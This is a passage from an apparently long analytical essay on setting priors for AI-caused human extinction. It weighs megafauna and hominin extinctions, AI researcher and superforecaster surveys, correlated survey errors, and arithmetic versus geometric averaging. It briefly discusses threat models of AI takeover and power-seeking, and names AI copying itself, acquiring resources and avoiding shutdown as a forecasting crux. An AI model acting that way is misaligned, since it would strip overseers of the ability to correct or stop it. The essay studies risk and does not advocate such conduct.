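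His summary gives a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% for the first fifty years and a geometric mean of 0.5%. The detailed section gives 8.2% and 0.9%, so the figures may come from different versions of his spreadsheet. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the smallest other value in the list. Shrinking the 10% estimate toward 6.7% gives 8.2%, and shrinking it toward 0.5% gives 2.4%.

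### Fifty years for a fast newcomer

The megafauna took far longer than fifty years to disappear. If half the large species in a region died out over 3,000 years at a constant rate, each had about a 1.1% chance of dying out in the first fifty. An analyst who wants a figure for 2100 has to decide how much faster AI would act than humans did.

Freitas-Groff combines two assumptions about how quickly AI would cause extinctions. Under the first, AI would move at the pace of a biological species, so he treats the human-based rates as zero for the first fifty years. Under the second, the number of extinctions depends on how much computation the more capable species has performed, so he estimates the total computation in human brains up to the time of the extinctions and compares it with a forecast of the computation available to AI. Under this second assumption, about a quarter of the effect on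 megafauna would occur within ten years and all of it within fifty.

The resulting mean is 1.6% for ten years, 6.7% for fifty years and 8.9% with no time limit. The second answer has a doubtful premise, since prehistoric hunters were probably held back by having to walk to new continents and raise enough children to fill them, not by slow thinking. AI systems could copy themselves much faster than people reproduce, but anything they did in the physical world would still depend on machines that take time to build.

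### What killed the megafauna

The analyst must also decide how many of the losses to attribute to humans. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt estimates that 34% of mammals went extinct in the Late Quaternary, between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. The background rate would have removed about 4% over the same period. He writes of "all mammals", but Freitas-Groff gives the same 34% for large and medium-sized mammals, which fits the fossil record much better because few small mammals died out.

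The losses were heaviest among the largest animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived. After reviewing the evidence, they conclude that humans were the main cause. Earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not selectively remove large animals. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, such as 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Spores of dung fungi show that large herbivores declined in parts of North America and Australia while the climate was stable.

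Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, using country-level data on large mammals worldwide. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Svenning worked on both.

Recent work elsewhere is more cautious. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that archaeological sites with megafauna remains are rare, and that two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to humans. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence inconclusive. Australia lost nearly 90% of its land species over 44 kg, and *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* describes the causes as poorly understood.

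One piece of direct evidence for hunting in Australia, a cut on the leg bone of an extinct giant kangaroo, is also weaker than it once seemed. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines the cut and finds that people probably made it after the bone had dried out or fossilized, perhaps while collecting fossils. This doesn't rule out hunting, but it leaves less evidence for it.

The dispute has little effect on the prior. If climate caused half of the losses, the human figure for megafauna drops from 50% to 25%, and the great ape figure from 6.25% to 3.1%. This halves the estimates, whereas the choice of denominator in this reference class can change the answer by a factor of 450.

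Surviving species also matter to anyone interested in more than extinction. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving species to reconstruct their past numbers. It found declines in 91% of them, which the spread of *Homo sapiens* explained better than climate did, and estimated that the total abundance of megafauna fell by 92% to 95%. An extinction prior counts all 139 species as successes. Some have since recovered because people decided to tolerate them. The European bison population has grown by more than 16,000% since the early 1960s, according to Svenning and colleagues. Its future still depends on human decisions, so it is a fair analogy for permanent disempowerment.

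### When newcomers cause extinctions

Most new predators don't wipe out their prey. As Steinhardt explains, prey evolve defences, and a predator that makes its prey scarce soon starves and gives the survivors time to recover. New diseases face a similar limit, because a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of bodies to infect. He concludes that a newcomer usually causes extinction only if two conditions hold:

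- The existing species has had no chance to adapt to the newcomer.
- The newcomer doesn't depend on that species to sustain itself.

Humans met both conditions in much of the world. They ate many kinds of food, so they could keep hunting a species as it became rare. They also coordinated well and used tools. Large mammals in Africa had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, and Steinhardt thinks this is why losses there were comparatively mild. In Australia, where animals had no such history, every land species of 50 kg or more disappeared.

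He argues that AI meets the first condition, since people haven't evolved a defence against something that copies itself and learns quickly. But people can adapt in ways mammoths couldn't, by passing laws, testing systems before release and switching off the ones that misbehave. Whether they could do this fast enough depends largely on how quickly AI improves and whether it hides its faults.

AI doesn't meet the second condition today, because people make its chips, maintain the buildings it runs in and supply its electricity. A system that killed everyone now would soon stop working. If robots eventually do all this work, the dependence will end. An analyst who relies on these conditions should therefore use a lower prior for the next few years than for the end of the century, and should consider how automated industry is as well as how intelligent AI is.

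Habitat destruction now threatens more species than hunting does, and it doesn't require any hostility toward them. This helps answer the objection that AI wouldn't hunt or eat people. Freitas-Groff treats disease, predation and overharvesting as examples of a general pattern in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. AI could fit that pattern if it wanted land and energy for its own purposes.

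### The other human species

In his argument with Grilo, Colbourn suggested looking at the other hominins. They are an attractive comparison because they lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and needed the same things, whereas elephants and early humans could often avoid each other. Unfortunately, the count could be almost any number.

A strict count includes only the Neanderthals, the one species of the roughly 18 in the genus *Homo* that *Homo sapiens* may have helped drive to extinction. That gives 5.6%, close to the figure for the average great ape. A looser count includes every extinct species in the genus, which is 17 of the 18, or 94%, because only *Homo sapiens* survives. The analyst's 10% estimate shrinks to 7.5% if she centres her prior on the strict count and rises to 58% if she centres it on the looser one.

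Both counts use the wrong denominator. *Homo habilis*, for example, died out more than a million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared, so its disappearance is no evidence about what happens when a species meets modern humans. Only species still alive when modern humans reached them belong in the class. If there were five such species, the strict count would give 20% and the loose one 100%. Five is a very small sample, and researchers disagree even about the Neanderthals, by far the best known of them.

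*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, which can overlap: small populations, the environment, competition and interbreeding. Modern humans spread through Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and the last Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. This timing makes it hard to rule out modern humans as a cause, but several recent studies suggest that Neanderthals were already vulnerable.

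*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* presents genetic and archaeological evidence that most late European Neanderthals descended from a population that expanded out of southwestern France from about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that scattered groups may have become trapped in areas where conditions were worsening and cut off from one another. It adds that nobody has substantiated direct fighting between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, but that the presence of *Homo sapiens* alone could have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory.

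Population size probably mattered a great deal. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* collects estimates of Europe's Neanderthal population that range from 5,000 to 150,000. In its model, a large, dense Neanderthal population in Iberia was resilient enough to survive unless something caused a sudden collapse. Today's eight billion people outnumber Europe's Neanderthals by at least 50,000 to one, so an extinction rate taken from hominins could be much too high for us. The comparison is less reassuring if AI could harm everyone at once, since a large population mainly protects a species against local bad luck.

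Interbreeding complicates the count further. In the dilution model, small groups of modern humans keep arriving, and the larger population gradually absorbs the Neanderthals. They vanish as a separate species without anyone having to kill or outcompete them, and some of their genes survive in people today. AI systems can't have children with humans, so a loss of this kind is poor evidence about AI. An analyst who accepts the dilution account should drop the Neanderthals from the class, because counting them in the denominator as survivors would be just as misleading as counting them as victims.

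That leaves her with a handful of lesser-known species, and researchers agree on what caused the extinction of hardly any of them. The hominins are a good reason to distrust a very narrow prior, but she can't use them to decide where to centre it.

### Objections to the comparison

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee version of the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence isn't sufficient for dominance. It may not even be the best explanation of human dominance. He notes that an uneducated human alone would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of our power comes from culture and technology accumulated over generations. AI systems learn from an enormous written record of that culture and can use the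 same technology, so this weakens the analogy less than it might seem to.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will design and train the AI. This major disanalogy is a good reason to choose a lower q, though he adds that whether our control will be good enough is a further question. The analyst risks double counting here, because the difficulty of building safe systems is already one of the six premises in Carlsmith's estimate.

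Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), reject the class itself. They regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and criticize the tendency to treat it as "akin to a separate species". If they are right, the record of past inventions is the better source for the prior. But neither that record nor the record of extinctions shows whether AI will remain a tool or come to pursue its own goals, and a forecaster has to judge that before choosing between them.

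A more statistical objection is that all the megafauna figures describe the effects of one newcomer, humans. The outcomes for the 57 species of giant herbivores are therefore not independent. If some accident of human biology made us unusually destructive, all 57 outcomes would reflect it.

There is some evidence that earlier hominins also caused extinctions. Neanderthals hunted straight-tusked elephants, among the largest mammals of their time, and *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* cites emerging evidence of megafauna extinctions before *Homo sapiens*, as do Svenning and colleagues. If this evidence holds up, earlier hominins also belong among the destructive newcomers, and counting one such species among the eight living apes understates how often a species like us has this effect. In Africa, however, the largest herbivores began to decline about four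 million years ago, well before any hominin could hunt them, according to *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*. Even if earlier hominins caused some extinctions, they were our close relatives, so their case is hardly independent of ours.

The objection that worries me-too sceptics and believers alike should be about how the class was chosen.

People compare AI with humans, rather than with another successful animal, because humans are intelligent and their intelligence seems to have been disastrous for other species. But sceptics about AI risk dispute whether greater intelligence leads to that result. Someone whose 10% estimate already rests partly on Bostrom's comparison with gorillas would be double counting if she also based her prior on the megafauna extinctions.

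Freitas-Groff reasonably replies that most arguments for AI risk, including the one from instrumental convergence, are about intelligence in general. If they are sound, their predictions should also hold for intelligent animals, and the animal record is one of the few places to check. The results so far are mixed. Humans behaved much as the arguments predict, while the other great apes took few resources from their neighbours and caused no known extinctions. Someone who accepts the arguments can answer that the other apes fall below some threshold of ability, but then humans are the only living species above it.

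A better test would compare many species to see whether the more intelligent ones cause more extinctions. Steinhardt looked for such a study and didn't find one. The closest was a 2022 paper by Dembitzer and colleagues, which studied the victims and reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the Late Quaternary extinctions. That is mildly encouraging for humans, although AI systems can learn about us from our writing, and no newcomer those mammals faced had a comparable source of information about them.

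## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

An analyst who can't choose between reference classes such as mammals, inventions and mammoths could instead take her prior from surveys and forecasting tournaments, whose participants have already thought about the danger from AI. These give her estimates for something close to the event she cares about, usually with a spread of opinion. But the participants have heard many of the arguments behind her own estimate, so their answers aren't the independent check she wants from a prior.

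### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The group asked respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, picked at random.

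| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

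The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. In 2022, about 150 people answered each of the first two versions, and the medians were the same and the means almost the same.

One curve can produce both the 5% and the 16% estimates, so an analyst doesn't have to decide which one AI researchers "really" believe. For the first version, quartiles of 1% and 20% would fit the published range of 19 points. Those quartiles are 1.4 units apart in log-odds, which matches a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 1. If that curve has a median of 5%, its mean is about 15%, close to the 16.2% in the survey. The fit can't be exact, because some researchers answered 0%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

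The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first version rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also has a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

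The doubling overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until it jumps to 10%. If we pool the three versions, about 47% of answers in 2023 were 10% or higher, compared with 51% in 2024, so a shift by about one researcher in twenty was enough to double the median. The doubling still matters for shrinkage. If the prior's width and the noise are both 1, the analyst in the running example shrinks her 10% estimate to 7.1% when the centre is 5%, but leaves it unchanged when the centre is 10%.

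The new answers were more than 18 months old when the group published them, so they can't reflect the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. This is a small advantage for someone who wants to update on those incidents separately, because the prior doesn't already include them.

### What the question was about

All of these questions cover outcomes besides extinction. AI Impacts deliberately included disempowerment because it cares about any outcome that effectively ends humanity's prospects. Grace acknowledges that it is therefore unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but says there is some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. If a third of the 5% were for extinction, the matching centre would be 1.7%, and the analyst's 10% would shrink to 4.2% instead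 of 7.1%. The one-third figure is a guess, and there is no good way to refine it using the survey.

Other expert figures sound alarming because they are about much milder events. A Delphi study in late 2025 questioned 272 experts over several rounds, letting them revise their answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody changes course. But a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also asked in late spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. That threshold is far more severe than the Delphi study's, but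 still well short of extinction.

Even for a fixed event, the wording affects the answer. Catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI are a subset of those caused by future AI advances, so the second version of the AI Impacts question should get a lower answer than the first. In both 2022 and 2023 it got a higher one, so researchers can't have been reporting a stable probability that they already had in mind. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

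AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The mean should, if anything, have been higher than the 16.2% in the table, since respondents were told to assume the advanced AI would exist and the category isn't limited to extinction and disempowerment. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes probably made people less willing to answer 50% or 80%.

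In the most extreme example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and her co-authors note that the two groups' answers differed by a factor of almost a million. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% estimate would be very weak evidence about the risk.

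AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and has no obvious reason to choose 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can hardly all stand for minuscule probabilities. The group also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have presumably met other examples of unlikely events, give similar or somewhat higher answers. This last reply is weaker because people who find AI alarming are more likely to think about it a lot. The first two are convincing evidence that the researchers meant roughly what they wrote, but they don't show that the researchers would have given the same answers in a different format.

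### Who answered

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take its survey, so the results could be well off if researchers' views affected their willingness to respond. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only about 41% of the whole population, and the true median would be below 5%.

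There is decent evidence against a bias of that size. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about those effects. Some of the measured bias is in the opposite direction, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment.

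A truly self-selected sample gave very different answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked their audience an adapted version of the first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band and a mean of 50.5%. Changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are plainly an unusual group. An analyst who took 50% as her centre would raise her 10% estimate to 25%.

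The choice of whom to invite can bias a survey even if the response rate is high. The December 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a separate concern that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That optimism could raise or lower their risk estimates, since someone who expects powerful AI soon may also expect it to be dangerous soon.

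Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because a person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of eventual disaster and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, as Grace and her co-authors admit. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited skilled forecasters. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The intervals come from the 2025 journal version of the survey paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the last column shows the running 10% estimate after shrinking it toward each median.

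| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median | 10% shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% | 5.5% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% | 6.9% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The AI experts' interval is very wide because there were few of them. The AI, nuclear and biological experts together numbered 59 and the general group only 15, compared with 88 superforecasters. The intervals also account only for chance variation in who took part, not for errors that most members of a group share.

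These figures are about the right event and have a deadline, so they fit the analyst's target much better than the AI Impacts medians do. Participants had months to read each other's reasoning and still didn't converge, which is odd if the groups differed mainly because one knew something the other didn't.

Researchers at the institute followed this up in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants spent about two months on it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried half were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Neither group moved far toward the other. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

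Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI would arrive this century. They disagreed mainly about which prior to start from, as Grilo and Colbourn did in their argument about mammals. The sceptics gave great weight to how rarely anything has come close to ending humanity, and they expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The worried participants thought building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise, and they took little comfort from humanity's long record of survival without such systems.

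The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly twenty-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. These outcomes include more than existential catastrophe, but the estimates suggest that part of the disagreement about 2100 is about how soon AI would cause such harm.

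If superforecasters give low numbers largely because they start from low base rates, as the collaboration suggests, then an analyst who adopts their median as her prior also adopts those base rates. She may be happy to do so, since they have probably weighed the reference classes more carefully than she has. But if she also includes the mammal rate as a separate candidate, she counts it twice.

### Their record on AI progress

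Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but some of the tournament's short-range questions had answers by 2025, and the institute compared the forecasts with them. Four of these questions were about AI. Three covered AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

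Both groups expected much slower progress than happened. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts 24.6%. They had given a gold medal by 2025 probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6% respectively, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

The superforecasters' errors on the AI questions do not establish that they are also wrong about extinction. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had little relation to their extinction estimates. The four AI results are also closely related, since whatever made systems better at one test helped with the others, so they are closer to one independent surprise than to four.

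The tournament's follow-up survey helps to separate views on when AGI will arrive from views on how dangerous it will be. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. If their only mistake was to expect AGI too late, fully correcting it would raise their estimate about fourfold, still far below the domain experts' 6% under the same assumption. To justify a larger correction, an analyst has to believe that the superforecasters also misjudged what AI would do once it arrived.

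Forecasters who assume that the world changes slowly will probably underestimate both AI progress and its consequences. The Olympiad forecast did underestimate progress, which gives some reason to suspect that the same forecasters underestimated the consequences too. But the missed forecast is not strong evidence about whether AI systems will kill people, because it concerns only the first step of a long argument.

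The pace of progress has also surprised AI researchers. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In the 2023 survey, they didn't expect machines to be able to do every occupation until 2116, though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Their record gives no strong reason to prefer them to the superforecasters on timing, and neither group has a record on extinction.

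People inside the AI companies give some of the highest estimates. SMARTmania describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. These people have seen unreleased systems and know how their employers handle them. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, so an average of their answers would mostly reflect whom Palisade knows.

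### Counting the same arguments twice

Suppose everyone, including the analyst, would start at 1% before hearing any arguments about AI, and the correct likelihood ratio for those arguments is 5. Researchers who have heard them should then answer 4.8%. If the analyst takes 4.8% as her prior and multiplies its odds by 5 for the same arguments, she gets 20% because she has counted the arguments twice.

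Shrinkage does less damage than this, because a weighted average of 4.8% and her own estimate always falls between the two. But it can make her overconfident. The formula assumes that the error in her estimate is independent of the prior, so her uncertainty narrows when the two agree. If both rely on instrumental convergence, for instance, and that claim is false, both are wrong for the same reason, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

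A simple model shows how much a large sample can help. Give each of n respondents an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two respondents' errors. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With no correlation this would be σ²/n, so the correlated group is only as informative as a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

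For 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent respondents is about 3.3. Adding another million respondents hardly changes this, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

The spread of answers isn't enough to estimate ρ. A mistake that every respondent makes shifts all their answers together, so it doesn't add to their disagreement, which has a variance of only (1 − ρ)σ². The AI Impacts answers have a standard deviation of about 1 in log-odds. The next table shows how large the shared error would be with that spread, for different values of ρ.

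| Correlation ρ | Effective number among 1,000 | Typical shared error, as a factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 100 |

By comparison, an analyst who treated 1,321 researchers as independent would expect their average to be off by only about 7% in the odds. Measuring ρ would require many questions of this kind with known answers, and none exist. A value near zero is hard to believe for people who attend the same conferences and have read the same few arguments.

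*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. Their overall answer was 10%, and making them reason for longer barely changed it. Developers train these models on heavily overlapping collections of text, which include the arguments about AI risk and very probably the earlier surveys, so the result should not count as 241 new opinions. A survey of people who have all read the same books has the same problem to a lesser degree.

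### What the spread of opinion is good for

The best defence of surveys is that they help an analyst estimate her individual error, even if they don't provide an independent prior. Part of her error is shared with other informed people, and the rest is her own. The individual part might come from an unusual reading of one premise, a persuasive friend or her mood when she chose the numbers, as Carlsmith admits of himself. A survey doesn't remove the shared part, but in a large sample the individual parts mostly cancel, so the distance between her answer and the group's centre is a fair guide to her individual error.

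The spread of estimates shows how unusual a forecaster's distance from the median is. If the median is 5% and the standard deviation is 1 in base-10 log-odds, an estimate of 10% is at about the 63rd percentile, which is unremarkable. An estimate of 90% is at about the 99th. It could still be right, but the forecaster should be able to name something she knows that nearly all the others don't.

If she can't name anything of the kind, then under this model she should move much further than halfway. Her estimate contains the shared error plus her own, while the survey's average contains the shared error and almost no other, so the average is better and she should adopt it. She should keep some distance from it only to the extent that she has studied the question more closely than the typical respondent, which isn't a high bar when just one in ten respondents had a particular interest in the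 question.

This makes a survey more useful for correcting an estimate than for supplying the prior. After adjusting the researchers' answers to her event and period, the analyst can use them to remove the error peculiar to her own estimate. To correct the error that remains, she needs a source that could be right even if the arguments about AI risk are wrong. The reference classes of mammals and inventions at least don't depend on those arguments, though she still has to decide how much weight to give each.

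The repair also works best when the respondents differ from the analyst in whatever way she suspects is biasing her estimate. Carlsmith mostly discusses AI risk with people who are already worried about it, and a survey of them could hardly have shown him that his estimate was too high. The AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject are a better check on his estimate, and their median in 2023 was 5%.

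## Combining candidates and setting the width

An analyst with several plausible reference classes and no favourite will probably want to average them, and the averaging rule can then matter more than the data. Freitas-Groff averaged his classes in two ways to estimate the chance of extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI. The arithmetic mean was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.032%, almost 120 times lower. With the width and the noise both at 1, the 10% estimate of the analyst in the running example shrinks to 6.2% if she centres her prior on the arithmetic mean and to 0.59% if she centres it on the geometric mean.

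### What each average assumes

Suppose exactly one class is the right guide to AI, but the analyst doesn't know which. Let w₁ be her probability that it is the first class and p₁ the chance of extinction if it is, and so on for the others. Her overall probability is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

This is a weighted arithmetic mean, and the highest figures dominate it. If she gives a 10% weight to a class in which half of all species die out, her answer is at least 5%, however safe the other classes are.

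She gets the geometric mean of odds by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. This suits forecasters who have judged the same evidence and whose errors multiply, because such errors tend to cancel on a log scale. It also reflects how low a very low forecast is, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean is 1.6%. If the second forecaster says 1 in 100,000 instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 10%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.16%. The pooled figure should fall this way when the second forecaster knows the subject well.

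The arithmetic mean fits reference classes better because, unlike forecasters, they are rival answers to the question of what AI resembles. If AI turns out to resemble a more capable species, the rarity of dangerous supernovas does not lower the risk from AI.

A single very low estimate can also greatly reduce the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's list of alleged extinction threats includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁶⁰. If he took that figure literally and weighted the list's sixteen yearly figures equally, it would lower their geometric mean by about forty orders of magnitude. His summary shows it as zero, and he usually replaces zeros, which limits the effect, but a physicist's calculation about the vacuum shouldn't affect a prior for AI at all.

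The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one exaggerated figure can inflate the whole result. Its weights must also be real probabilities, and an analyst who thinks AI partly resembles several classes may struggle to say what each probability refers to.

### Freitas-Groff's weights

Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights. He then gives less weight to figures that largely repeat each other, and adjusts the weights further where he thinks the intuitive case for a class is strong enough. He gives the most weight to the class of more capable species, less to other alleged extinction threats, and far less to the remaining classes, which he considers much less informative.

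Weights of about 53% for species, 38% for alleged threats and 3% each for inventions, product defects and existing AI systems would reproduce both of his averages almost exactly. Other sets of weights could do so too, but these show how differently the two rules work:

- In the arithmetic mean, the species class supplies about 95% of the total. Cutting the figure for alleged threats to a tenth of its value would change almost nothing.
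- In the geometric mean, the same cut would lower the result from 0.032% to about 0.013%.
- Moving ten percentage points of weight from alleged threats to species would raise the arithmetic mean from 3.7% to 4.4%, but would double the geometric mean.

He applied each rule within the classes as well as between them. Taking his geometric mean for each class and then averaging those means arithmetically, with the same weights, gives 0.37%, which is roughly ten times his fully geometric result and a tenth of his fully arithmetic one.

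Freitas-Groff's reasons for the weights are of mixed quality. In a reply to a reader, he says he raised the weight on species after looking into the extinct relatives of modern humans. He found their base rate too unclear to include as a separate class, but thought it was probably similar to the rate he already had for species. A rate that unclear can't give the species figure much support. He also gives the second-highest weight to alleged threats, though he expects that class to produce too low a prior. An analyst who thinks a class's figure is too low should raise the figure before averaging rather than reduce the class's weight, because the weight should reflect how likely the class is to be the right guide.

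Freitas-Groff recommends updating from the prior by asking what odds ratio the arguments about AI imply. He says his final probabilities are higher than his priors.

### A two-billion-fold dispute about war

The choice of averaging rule has produced a much larger disagreement about the risk of extinction from war. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%, or about 0.012% a year on average. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, explain the calculation. They assume that wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths will keep breaking out about once every two years. They then take a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor. They use it to calculate the chance that a single war kills eight billion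 people, and apply that chance to the number of wars expected by 2100.

Vasco Grilo, who started from the mammal rate in his bet about AI, suspected that the power law greatly exaggerated the largest wars. He took yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, expressed them as a share of the world's population and kept the worst tenth of the years, about twenty. He assumed civilians made up half of war deaths. Then he fitted all 111 types of curve in a standard software library and took the median result of the 100 that fitted best. This gave a yearly extinction risk of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, lower than Clare's figure by a factor of about two billion.

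The data explain hardly any of that gap. When Grilo fitted a power law to his own data, he got 0.0122% a year, almost the same as Clare's figure. The arithmetic mean of his 100 best curves was 0.13% a year, ten times *higher* than Clare's figure and some twenty billion times higher than the median. The geometric mean was zero, because some of the curves stop before they reach the death of everyone and so give it zero probability.

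Curves that fit the record about equally well can disagree this much because they all extend far beyond it. On Grilo's assumptions, the worst year in the data killed about 0.3% of humanity, so each curve must be extended to an event more than 300 times as large.

Clare agreed that his own estimate was too high and that he should have allowed for other curves. But he thought Grilo had overcorrected, and gave several reasons:

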